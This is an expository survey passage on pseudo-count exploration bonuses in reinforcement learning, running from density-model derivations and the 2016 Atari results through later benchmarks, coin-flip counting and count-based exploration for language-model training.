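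Veness, Bellemare and colleagues (2014) had already used density models of Atari screens for another purpose in *Compress and Control*, to estimate how much reward would follow a given screen. They trained a separate density model for each combination of action and total future reward, using the screens where that action was followed by that total. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each total given the current screen and action. With SkipCTS as the density model, their agent learned to play Pong almost optimally.

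Veness and colleagues also tried SkipCTS as a forward model, which predicts future frames for a planner to search through. The best of these agents scored no more than −14 in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, and did no better than random play in Q*bert and Freeway. SkipCTS had achieved low log loss on the next frame, but this was evidently not enough for planning many frames ahead. They thought it was too early for general conclusions, but in these games their density-based method worked much better with an imperfect model.

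### Two probabilities and a count

A state can have the same probability after very different numbers of visits. A probability of 0.03 could reflect 3 visits in 100 steps or 3,000 in 100,000. One more visit distinguishes the two cases, because it raises the first probability much more than the second. The pseudo-count therefore also uses the recoding probability $\rho'_n(x)$, the probability the model gives $x$ just after training on $x$ once more. A CTS model can calculate this without changing its stored counts.

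Bellemare and colleagues treat both probabilities as if they came from simple counting, with $\hat N$ visits to $x$ out of a total of $\hat n$:

$$\rho_n(x)=\frac{\hat N}{\hat n},\qquad \rho'_n(x)=\frac{\hat N+1}{\hat n+1}.$$

The first equation gives $\hat N=\rho_n\hat n$. Substituting this into the second gives $\hat n=(1-\rho'_n)/(\rho'_n-\rho_n)$, and so

$$\hat N_n(x)=\frac{\rho_n(x)\,\big(1-\rho'_n(x)\big)}{\rho'_n(x)-\rho_n(x)}.$$

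If a model records frequencies, a state seen 3 times in 100 has probability 3/100 before another visit and 4/101 after it. The formula gives $\hat n=100$ and $\hat N=3$, the true figures. If the model adds a constant to each state's count (one half for the KT estimator), the pseudo-count is the real count plus that constant.

The formula gives a positive, finite pseudo-count only if training on a state raises its probability. If the probability stays the same, the pseudo-count is infinite, and if it falls, the pseudo-count is negative. Bellemare and colleagues call a model learning-positive if training on a state never lowers that state's probability.

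### Familiar parts in an unfamiliar combination

Pseudo-counts differ from real counts when the model generalises. Suppose an image has two pixels and a model predicts each one independently. In 100 frames, each pixel has been lit 10 times, but the two have never been lit together.

| Pixels lit | Real count | Probability before | Probability after one more | Pseudo-count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0119 | 5.3 |
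| The first only | 10 | 0.0900 | 0.0981 | 10.0 |
| Neither | 80 | 0.8100 | 0.8118 | 85.5 |

The model gives the unseen combination a pseudo-count of 5.3 because both of its parts are familiar. This is useful if the pixels belong to two cars on a road. Cars can appear in many arrangements, and an agent that got a large bonus for each new one would have little reason to explore anything else.

It is harmful if the combination matters. Suppose one pixel shows that the player is holding a key and the other that the player is standing at a locked door. The agent should try holding the key at the door, but the bonus $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$ for doing so is only 0.43, compared with 0.32 for holding the key somewhere else. The 2016 model can learn correlations between adjacent pixels, but it has no direct way to connect distant ones.

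The frame can also lack relevant information, since shrinking the image may erase small objects and games can have variables that never appear on the screen. Bellemare and colleagues judged that the current frame is informative enough to guide exploration in many games.

Specifying a density model amounts to choosing a measure of similarity between states, as Veness and colleagues observed in 2014. The 2016 paper leaves open which measure suits exploration. Saade, Kapturowski and colleagues (2024) make the choice explicit in *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-Term Novelty-Based Exploration*. Their method, RECODE, represents states as points in a chosen space and estimates visit counts for clusters of nearby points.

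### Prediction gain and information gain

Other researchers had rewarded agents for learning something new, an approach known as intrinsic motivation. One measure of learning is the prediction gain,

$$\mathrm{PG}_n(x)=\log\rho'_n(x)-\log\rho_n(x).$$

With base-2 logarithms, this is the number of bits the model saves when it encodes the same state a second time. For the state seen 3 times in 100, the code length falls from 5.06 bits to 4.66, a gain of 0.40 bits. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a similar quantity, compression progress, in 1991.

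With natural logarithms, the pseudo-count is approximately $1/(e^{\mathrm{PG}}-1)$, which gives 3.12 instead of 3 in the same example. The approximation improves as $\rho'_n(x)$ approaches zero, so it is very accurate for whole frames, which typically have tiny probabilities.

Information gain is a related measure for Bayesian mixtures. It is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the weights before and after an observation,

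$$\mathrm{IG}_n(x)=\sum_\rho w'(\rho)\,\log\frac{w'(\rho)}{w(\rho)},$$

where $w$ and $w'$ are the old and new weights. It is zero if the observation leaves the weights unchanged. Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper connects these quantities for a mixture of learning-positive models:

$$\mathrm{IG}_n(x)\le\mathrm{PG}_n(x)\le\frac{1}{\hat N_n(x)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{PG}_n(x)\le\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat N_n(x)}}.$$

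The state seen 3 times in 100 can be modeled with a mixture over all its possible frequencies whose predictions match the observed frequencies. The information gain is then 0.15 and the prediction gain is 0.28, below the two upper limits of 0.33 and 0.58.

The first inequality is not guaranteed for CTS, because its mixture includes sequences that switch from a model that assigns $x$ a high probability to one that doesn't, and these are not learning-positive. The limits on prediction gain follow from algebra alone, so they hold whenever training on $x$ raises its probability.

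### How quickly the bonus should shrink

Theorem 1 would allow bonuses based on either $1/\hat N$ or $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$. Bellemare and colleagues chose the square root because Kolter and Ng (2009) showed, in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, that a bonus no larger than $\beta/N^p$, with $p$ greater than 1/2, cannot provide a PAC-MDP guarantee.

The proof uses a choice between two slot machines. The first pays 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing. The second always pays slightly less than 3/4, and the agent knows this. After $N$ pulls, the first machine's average payout typically differs from 3/4 by about $0.43/\sqrt N$. A bonus of $1/\sqrt N$ is always 2.3 times this error, but a bonus of $1/N$ is only 23 per cent of it after 100 pulls and 2.3 per cent after 10,000. With the $1/N$ bonus, a run of bad luck can therefore make the better machine look worse. The agent then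 switches to the second machine, learns nothing new from it and never goes back. Kolter and Ng prove that the probability of such a permanent mistake is more than 15 per cent in some environments.

When a model only records frequencies, its pseudo-counts equal the real counts $N$, so by Theorem 1 both prediction gain and information gain are below $1/N$. Bonuses proportional to either quantity therefore shrink too quickly for a PAC-MDP guarantee. This argument applies only to the immediate gain. Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter showed in 2013 that an agent can behave optimally if it maximises the sum of its future information gains.

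Whether a $1/N$ bonus explores too little also depends on the standard used to judge it. Kolter and Ng recommend a bonus of $\beta/(1+N)$. With it, their algorithm does almost as well as the best Bayesian policy, which maximises expected reward over a fixed horizon, on all but a polynomial number of steps. It also outperformed MBIE-EB in a small five-state simulation. A Bayesian agent stops experimenting once new information can no longer increase its expected reward within its horizon, as in the example of the two levers. The more demanding PAC-MDP standard requires near-optimal behaviour in every environment, whatever the agent's prior. In the slot-machine example, the agent that fails this standard loses only a little reward per pull.

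The guarantee of MBIE-EB doesn't apply to the square-root bonus in Atari games. That guarantee depends on exact counts of state-action pairs, while the bonus Bellemare and colleagues used in the games depends only on the frame. They were confident that researchers could prove similar results for pseudo-counts in large state spaces, but they did not prove any.

### When pseudo-counts follow real counts

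Theorem 2 of the 2016 paper gives the long-run ratio of pseudo-counts to real ones. Let $\mu_n(x)=N_n(x)/n$ be the observed frequency of state $x$, and suppose it settles at some value $\mu(x)$. Let $r(x)$ be the limit of $\rho_n(x)/\mu_n(x)$, and let $\dot r(x)$ be the limit of

$$\frac{\rho'_n(x)-\rho_n(x)}{\mu'_n(x)-\mu_n(x)},$$

which compares how much one more visit changes the model's probability and the observed frequency. If both limits exist and $\dot r(x)$ is positive, the pseudo-count divided by the real count tends to

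$$\frac{r}{\dot r}\cdot\frac{1-\mu r}{1-\mu},$$

with $r$, $\dot r$ and $\mu$ all taken at the state $x$. The second fraction is close to 1 for a state that is rare and has a low probability under the model. What matters then is $r/\dot r$. A model can give a rare state a tenth of its true frequency and still produce the right count, provided that one more visit also raises the probability by a tenth of the right amount.

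This is why the speed of learning matters. Consider a model that moves each probability a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards 1 when the state occurs, and the same fraction towards 0 when it doesn't. Its pseudo-count is

$$\hat N_n(x)=\rho_n(x)\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

If the learning rate $\alpha$ is $1/(n+1)$ after $n$ frames, the pseudo-count is $n\rho_n(x)$, the real count. If $\alpha$ stays at 0.01, a state that makes up a tenth of all frames keeps a pseudo-count of about 10 however long the agent plays, so its bonus never fades. If $\alpha$ falls like $n^{-2/3}$, the model still learns the correct frequencies, but after a million frames the same state has a pseudo-count of about 1,000 instead of 100,000. Pseudo-counts grow in proportion to real counts only if $\alpha$ falls like $1/n$. The estimators in CTS meet this condition if they weight all past symbols equally, but not if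 they discount old symbols, as the enhanced version of CTS does.

For a model that adds fixed constants to a table of counts, the ratio tends to 1 for every state with a positive long-run frequency. We can learn little from this result or Theorem 2 about the early stages of learning, when the bonus matters most. An agent that is still learning also keeps changing its behaviour, so the frequencies may not settle. Most exact screens never recur often enough to have a meaningful long-run frequency.

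A model that multiplies pixel probabilities usually gives counts that are too low. Suppose ten pixels light up together in 1,000 of 10,000 frames. If the model treats them as independent, one more such frame raises all ten probabilities, so the percentage increase in their product is about ten times too large, and the pseudo-count is 111 instead of 1,000. If the model could predict each pixel after the first perfectly from its neighbour, the pseudo-count would be 1,000.

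Bellemare and colleagues extend Theorem 2 to such models in an appendix, but their formula is correct only when no pixel has a context. For example, if two pixels are each lit half the time, independently of each other, and the model predicts the second from the first by simple counting, the product of the two predictions is exactly the observed frequency of the pair. The pseudo-count therefore equals the real count, but the published formula gives 1.5 times that. The error arises because the proof assumes each conditional prediction is based on all $n$ frames, when it is based only on those in which its context occurred.

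### A test in Freeway

Bellemare and colleagues checked their pseudo-counts in Freeway, a game in which the player moves a chicken across a busy road. When the chicken reaches the top of the screen, the player scores and the chicken returns to the bottom. The researchers had the program wait for 250,000 frames, move up for 250,000, and then do both again. They recorded pseudo-counts for the chicken's starting position and for its arrival at the top.

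The pseudo-count for a crossing was almost zero the first time one occurred. It then grew roughly in line with the number of crossings, although the cars were in different places each time. It always stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position. It also rose slightly during the second waiting period, when there were no crossings, because the two scenes share much of their structure.

By the end, the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times, a ratio of 109 to 1. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these figures, and their ratio was different. If all pseudo-counts were too low by the same factor, a smaller $\beta$ would correct the bonus. Unequal errors are more serious because they change which states the agent prefers.

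The real counts are also an inexact standard, because they group together all frames with the chicken in a given place. Counting each distinct frame separately would take the positions of the cars into account and give much smaller counts. The test covered only one game, a scripted sequence of moves and two scenes with very different frequencies, so it provides little evidence about how well the model ranks states that are closer in familiarity.

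## What the exploration bonus achieved on Atari games

In the Freeway test the program followed a script, so the pseudo-counts had no influence on its moves. To find out whether they help an agent explore, Bellemare and colleagues turned them into rewards. At every step the agent received the game's own reward plus

$$R^+(x)=\beta\,\big(\hat N_n(x)+0.01\big)^{-1/2}.$$

They set $\beta$ to 0.05 after trying a coarse range of values. A state with a pseudo-count of zero earns a bonus of 0.5, and the bonus falls to about 0.05 at a pseudo-count of 1 and 0.03 at 3. The 0.01 added to the pseudo-count keeps the bonus finite for a completely new state.

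### How the agent learns from the bonus

The agent was a version of the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes the screen as input and estimates a value $Q$ for each action, the discounted sum of future rewards. An ordinary DQN explores by the ε-greedy rule, taking a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest $Q$. Adding the bonus to the reward makes $Q$ include future bonuses too, as the state values in MBIE-EB do.

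The network trains on stored steps from earlier play. For each one, ordinary Q-learning moves $Q(x_t,a_t)$ towards $r_t+\gamma\max_a Q(x_{t+1},a)$, where $r_t$ includes the bonus. This target looks only one step ahead. If picking up a key leads to a reward 100 steps later, the higher value has to spread back through about 100 successive updates before it reaches the key, and by then an exploration bonus may have faded. Bellemare and colleagues therefore mixed in the Monte Carlo return, the discounted sum of the rewards the agent actually went on to receive:

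$$(1-\eta)\Big[r_t+\gamma\max_a Q(x_{t+1},a)\Big]+\eta\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k r_{t+k}.$$

The constant $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets the proportions. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the Monte Carlo return immediately includes 37 per cent of a reward 100 steps away. But it also reflects every random or mistaken move the agent made in between, so it can undervalue a good action.

### Montezuma's Revenge

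Bellemare and colleagues tested the bonus on five games in which ε-greedy exploration is inefficient. The hardest was Montezuma's Revenge, whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. To leave the first room, the player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, fetch a key and carry it back to one of two doors. Most earlier agents averaged close to zero points in this game.

After 50 million frames, about ten days of continuous play, the agent with the bonus had seen 15 rooms, compared with two for the agent without it. The agent with the bonus averaged 2,461 points then and 3,439 at 100 million frames, more than anyone had previously reported. Its best run consistently reached 6,600. Without the Monte Carlo return, the bonus still made the agent explore much more, but the agent's value estimates soon became unreliable and its performance deteriorated.

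The map of rooms includes every room the agent visited at least once, so it shows how far the agent got but not how reliably. Visiting 15 rooms is also not enough to finish the level. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), a player must visit at least that many, collect three of the four keys, and save two of them for the last few rooms.

### Sixty games with a different agent

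The second test used A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), an algorithm that learns a policy and a value function separately while several copies of the agent play in parallel. Bellemare and colleagues ran it on 60 games for 200 million frames, with and without the bonus. They lowered $\beta$ to 0.01, so a completely new state earned a bonus of 0.1. Plain A3C failed to score 50 per cent better than random play in 15 games, and A3C with the bonus failed to do so in 10.

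The appendix names only 14 of the 15 games where plain A3C failed. The missing one is probably Montezuma's Revenge, where plain A3C averaged 0.06 points. The lists also show that the bonus hurt performance on Double Dunk and Ice Hockey, which are listed as failures only with the bonus.

Average scores were just as mixed. In the stochastic setting, where the console sometimes repeats the previous action instead of taking the one the agent chose, plain A3C had the best score in 26 games, A3C with the bonus in 24 and DQN in 8.

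| Game (stochastic setting) | A3C | A3C with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0 | 27 |
| Kangaroo | 47 | 5,476 |
| Zaxxon | 121 | 7,956 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.06 | 143 |
| Venture | 0 | 0 |
| H.E.R.O. | 32,613 | 15,077 |
| Up and Down | 34,363 | 8,706 |

With the bonus, A3C made progress in several games where it had learned nothing without it, but lost more than half its score in some games where it was already doing well. An agent rewarded for novelty spends time on unfamiliar screens that are worth no points.

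The score of 143 in Montezuma's Revenge also depended on treating the loss of a life as the end of a game, as many researchers did at the time. The agent then learns as if no reward could follow a death, although the player carries on with the next life. Without this treatment, A3C with the bonus averaged 1,127 points in the stochastic setting, about eight times as many, and reached a maximum of 3,600.

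Bellemare and colleagues also used A3C to compare bonuses based on $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$, $1/\hat N$ and prediction gain. Prediction gain did best at first, all three were level by 50 million frames, and by 200 million the square-root bonus was ahead of both prediction gain and no bonus. The $1/\hat N$ bonus did poorly, which they tentatively attributed to how abruptly it falls. The formulas make this plausible. As a pseudo-count rises from 0.01 to 3, the square-root bonus shrinks by a factor of about 12, prediction gain by 16 and $1/\hat N$ by 150. From 3 to 300, they shrink by factors of 10, 86 and 100 respectively, so prediction gain shrinks much faster than the square-root bonus only once a state is fairly familiar. The result agrees with the theory of Kolter and Ng, though it comes from a single learning algorithm.

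### Replacing CTS with a neural network

CTS learns quickly, but it is a crude model of images. In 2017 Ostrovski and colleagues replaced it with PixelCNN, a convolutional neural network that predicts each pixel from those above it and to its left. PixelCNN can use much more of the image than the four neighbouring pixels CTS uses, and it applies what it learns about an object in one place to the same object elsewhere.

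The pseudo-count formula assumes a model that trains once on each frame, in order, and learns more slowly as data accumulate. Neural networks usually train on random batches, often at a fixed learning rate. Ostrovski and colleagues found that they could train PixelCNN on the frames in order, but it worked best with a constant learning rate, which would have kept the bonus from fading. They therefore shrank the prediction gain by hand:

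$$\hat N_n(x)=\Big(\exp\big(c\,n^{-1/2}\max(\mathrm{PG}_n(x),0)\big)-1\Big)^{-1},$$

with $c=0.1$. Replacing negative gains with zero deals with occasions when training on a frame lowers its probability. They also cut the network from 15 main blocks to two, because each step of play required two evaluations and an update.

These changes make the pseudo-count behave less like a true count. If a state's prediction gain stays constant, its pseudo-count grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$ instead of $n$. After a hundred times as many frames, the bonus falls to about a third of its earlier value, whereas with a true count of a regularly visited state it would fall to a tenth. Ostrovski and colleagues chose this schedule because it gave the best exploration in hard games such as Montezuma's Revenge, not because the theory required it.

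With DQN as the agent, the PixelCNN bonus nevertheless reached a higher maximum score than the CTS bonus in 52 of 57 games. It scored 15,807 points against 8,359 in Private Eye, and 1,356 against 82 in Venture. CTS did better in Montezuma's Revenge, with 3,706 points against 2,514. These scores are averages over only three runs.

PixelCNN's prediction gains varied less from one frame to the next than those of CTS and rose more sharply at rare events. To test whether sharing parameters between positions explained this advantage, Ostrovski and colleagues built a version of CTS with one set of parameters for the whole image. This version did about as well as PixelCNN in games with frequent rewards, such as Q\*bert, but no better than ordinary CTS in Gravitar, Private Eye and Venture, where rewards are rare. Sharing parameters therefore made the bonus less harmful in easier games, but improvement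 in games with rare rewards required a better model.

Part of the improvement over plain DQN came from the Monte Carlo return, which only the agents with a bonus used. To separate the two effects, Ostrovski and colleagues tested DQN with and without the bonus and the Monte Carlo return, in all four combinations. The Monte Carlo return accounted for most or all of the gain in Bank Heist and Time Pilot, and for most of the loss in Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout. In the hardest games with sparse rewards, neither change did much alone, but together they produced rapid progress, because the bonus gave the agent something to learn from and the Monte Carlo return let it learn before the bonus faded.

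### Several bonuses on one agent

By 2019 researchers had proposed many other bonuses, but they had usually tested them with different agents and amounts of training. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) compared several of them on Rainbow, a stronger descendant of DQN, in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*. They published an extended version the next year, *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*.

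Besides pseudo-counts from CTS and PixelCNN, the bonuses tested included two based on prediction error. The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) rewards the agent when the module predicts the result of an action badly. Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to copy the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. Its bonus is the copying error, which is usually smaller on familiar screens. The baselines were Rainbow with ε-greedy exploration and Rainbow with NoisyNets, neither of which uses a bonus. NoisyNets adds learned amounts of random noise to the network's weights.

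Each agent trained for 200 million frames in the stochastic setting, with five runs per game. Ali Taïga and colleagues tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge and used the same settings for every game. In the table, the first four games are hard to explore and the last three are easy.

| Game | ε-greedy | CTS | PixelCNN | RND | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 5,199 | 2,435 |
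| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 19,422 | 4,340 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,246 | 1,338 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,537 | 1,555 | 1,646 |
| Asterix | 17,337 | 14,856 | 19,092 | 18,773 | 42,993 |
| Space Invaders | 4,172 | 2,229 | 4,218 | 3,232 | 9,719 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 27,028 | 11,186 | 11,821 | 20,898 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the CTS bonus did about as well as the newer RND, and both scored more than six times as much as ε-greedy. The bonuses helped little in other games. Across all 60 games, CTS had a higher final score than ε-greedy in 18, a lower one in 41 and the same one in the remaining game. Many of these differences are small, but in Elevator Action the CTS agent scored 0 and the ε-greedy agent scored 75,946.

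Tuning might have explained these results, so Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned CTS and RND on five easier games. Both kept their advantage in Montezuma's Revenge, but neither improved much outside those five games. Extending training to a billion frames didn't help in the hard games either, except for RND in Montezuma's Revenge.

A better learning algorithm was enough to match some of the earlier gains credited to the bonus. Rainbow without any bonus scored higher in Private Eye, Gravitar and Venture than DQN had with PixelCNN, though in Solaris it scored only 1,793 points to the latter's 5,502. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that changes of agent may also explain the recent gains in Montezuma's Revenge. That is a reasonable explanation for the improvement from one bonus to the next, since they found little difference between CTS, PixelCNN and RND. But it can't explain the gap between 780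 and 5,028 points, because the agent was the same.

The benchmark omitted the Monte Carlo return, which made the comparison cleaner but may have removed the conditions under which bonuses work. Rainbow's targets include the actual rewards from only three steps, and Ostrovski and colleagues had found that the bonus did little in the sparsest games unless the agent could learn from more distant rewards. Ali Taïga and colleagues offer another explanation, that Rainbow may not need a bonus to learn from rare events because it already replays surprising steps more often. This could explain why the bonus is redundant in many games, but replay can't help an agent learn from events it has never reached.

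These objections leave open whether a bonus combined with Monte Carlo returns would help Rainbow in more of the hard games. But they do little to support the claim that the bonus is a general improvement, because the 2016 test with A3C also found large losses along with gains.

### Later exploration methods

Other methods soon beat these scores in Montezuma's Revenge. Ali Taïga and colleagues cite about 14,000 points for the original RND agent, enough to finish the first level, and 400,000 for Go-Explore. The RND agent trained on 1.97 billion frames, compared with 100 million for the 2016 agent, and used other techniques that the benchmark left out.

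Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there. It groups similar situations into cells, and the definition of a cell can include much of what a density model would have to learn. *TopoExplore* (2026), which still uses Go-Explore as a baseline, defines cells in Montezuma's Revenge by level, room, keys and approximate position. These are all read from the console's memory, whereas the 2016 agent received only the screen as input.

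Very high scores in this game also need checking. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a bug that lets an agent collect a reward by touching a platform while carrying a key, fetch the key again when it reappears, and repeat this forever without exploring further.

DeepMind's Agent57 (2020) beat the standard human benchmark in all 57 games of the usual Atari set. It combines a novelty bonus with a mechanism that adjusts how strongly the agent explores and how much weight it gives to distant rewards. Bonuses thus remained useful in larger agents, but CTS was no longer the usual way to compute them.

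### Counting with coin flips

Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, stopped using a density model to avoid its restrictions. A density model must be learning-positive, output normalised probabilities and update exactly once per visit. Their Coin Flip Network can use any neural architecture and train on batches.

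Each time the agent visits a state, the method flips $d$ coins and stores the results as a vector $c_i$ of +1s and −1s. The network $f$ learns to predict the vector from the state. Since the flips are random, the best it can do for a state with $n$ visits is to output the average of that state's vectors. Positive and negative flips increasingly cancel out, and the expected squared length of the average gives the inverse count:

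$$\mathbb E\left[\frac1d\left\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n c_i\right\|^2\right]=\frac1n.$$

For example, suppose there are four coins and three visits. One coin lands the same way every time, and the others each split two to one. The average is 1 or −1 for the first coin and 1/3 or −1/3 for each of the others, so the mean square is (1 + 3/9)/4 = 1/3, which corresponds to three visits. Other flips could give different estimates, and using more coins reduces this noise.

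The network may output almost zero for a state unlike any in its training data, which would imply a very large count. Lobel and colleagues correct this by adding the output of a fixed random network, scaled so that a new state starts with a pseudo-count of about 1.

In a grid world where the true counts were known, the coin-flip estimates were accurate, while PixelCNN gave about the same bonus to states visited once and 25 times. The better counts gave no clear advantage in Montezuma's Revenge, where the coin-flip method, PixelCNN and RND all performed similarly. The coin-flip method did better than RND when Lobel and colleagues made the game's response to actions more random, and also in most of their simulated robot tasks. They did not test CTS.

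### Pseudo-counts for language models

*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) later applied coin-flip counts to training large language models on people's preferences between responses. The bonus rewards the model for kinds of response it has rarely produced. A small network estimates the counts from a fixed language model's internal representation of each prompt and response.

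In mathematics and similar tasks, a model often receives a reward only for its final answer, and training can lead it to repeat a few familiar approaches. In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) add a bonus for unfamiliar reasoning. They rejected density-based pseudo-counts because these need normalised probabilities and make efficient batching impossible. Their method, MERCI, estimates an inverse count at each token and takes the square root of the sum. For 100 tokens with an inverse count of 0.01 each, this gives a bonus of 1. Taking the square root at each token first would give 10 and reward the model for long answers. They report better results than strong baselines in mathematics and in writing database queries.

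Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, use coin-flip counts in Monte Carlo tree search. Their search rule has the same form as the one in MC-AIXI-CTW, with a square-root term that favours rarely tried branches. When the branches are pieces of text, two wordings of the same argument have separate visit counts, so the search keeps returning to an idea it has already explored. They prove that, in a simplified setting where every inferior option has $m$ equivalent versions, the search eventually loses $m$ times as much reward with separate counts as with shared ones.

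Replacing the visit counts in the exploration term with coin-flip estimates based on the language model's internal representations lets similar branches share a count. With the trained model held fixed, this change raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 3.79 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.71 for Qwen3-4B. Using the new counts in training as well gave gains of 4.96 and 4.37 points over standard tree search. The fixed-model comparison is good evidence that the counts themselves matter, because nothing else about the search changed. The method's success still depends on which branches the model represents as similar. Two arguments that differ only in one decisive step could share a count, much as the two-pixel model treated holding a key at a locked door as familiar.
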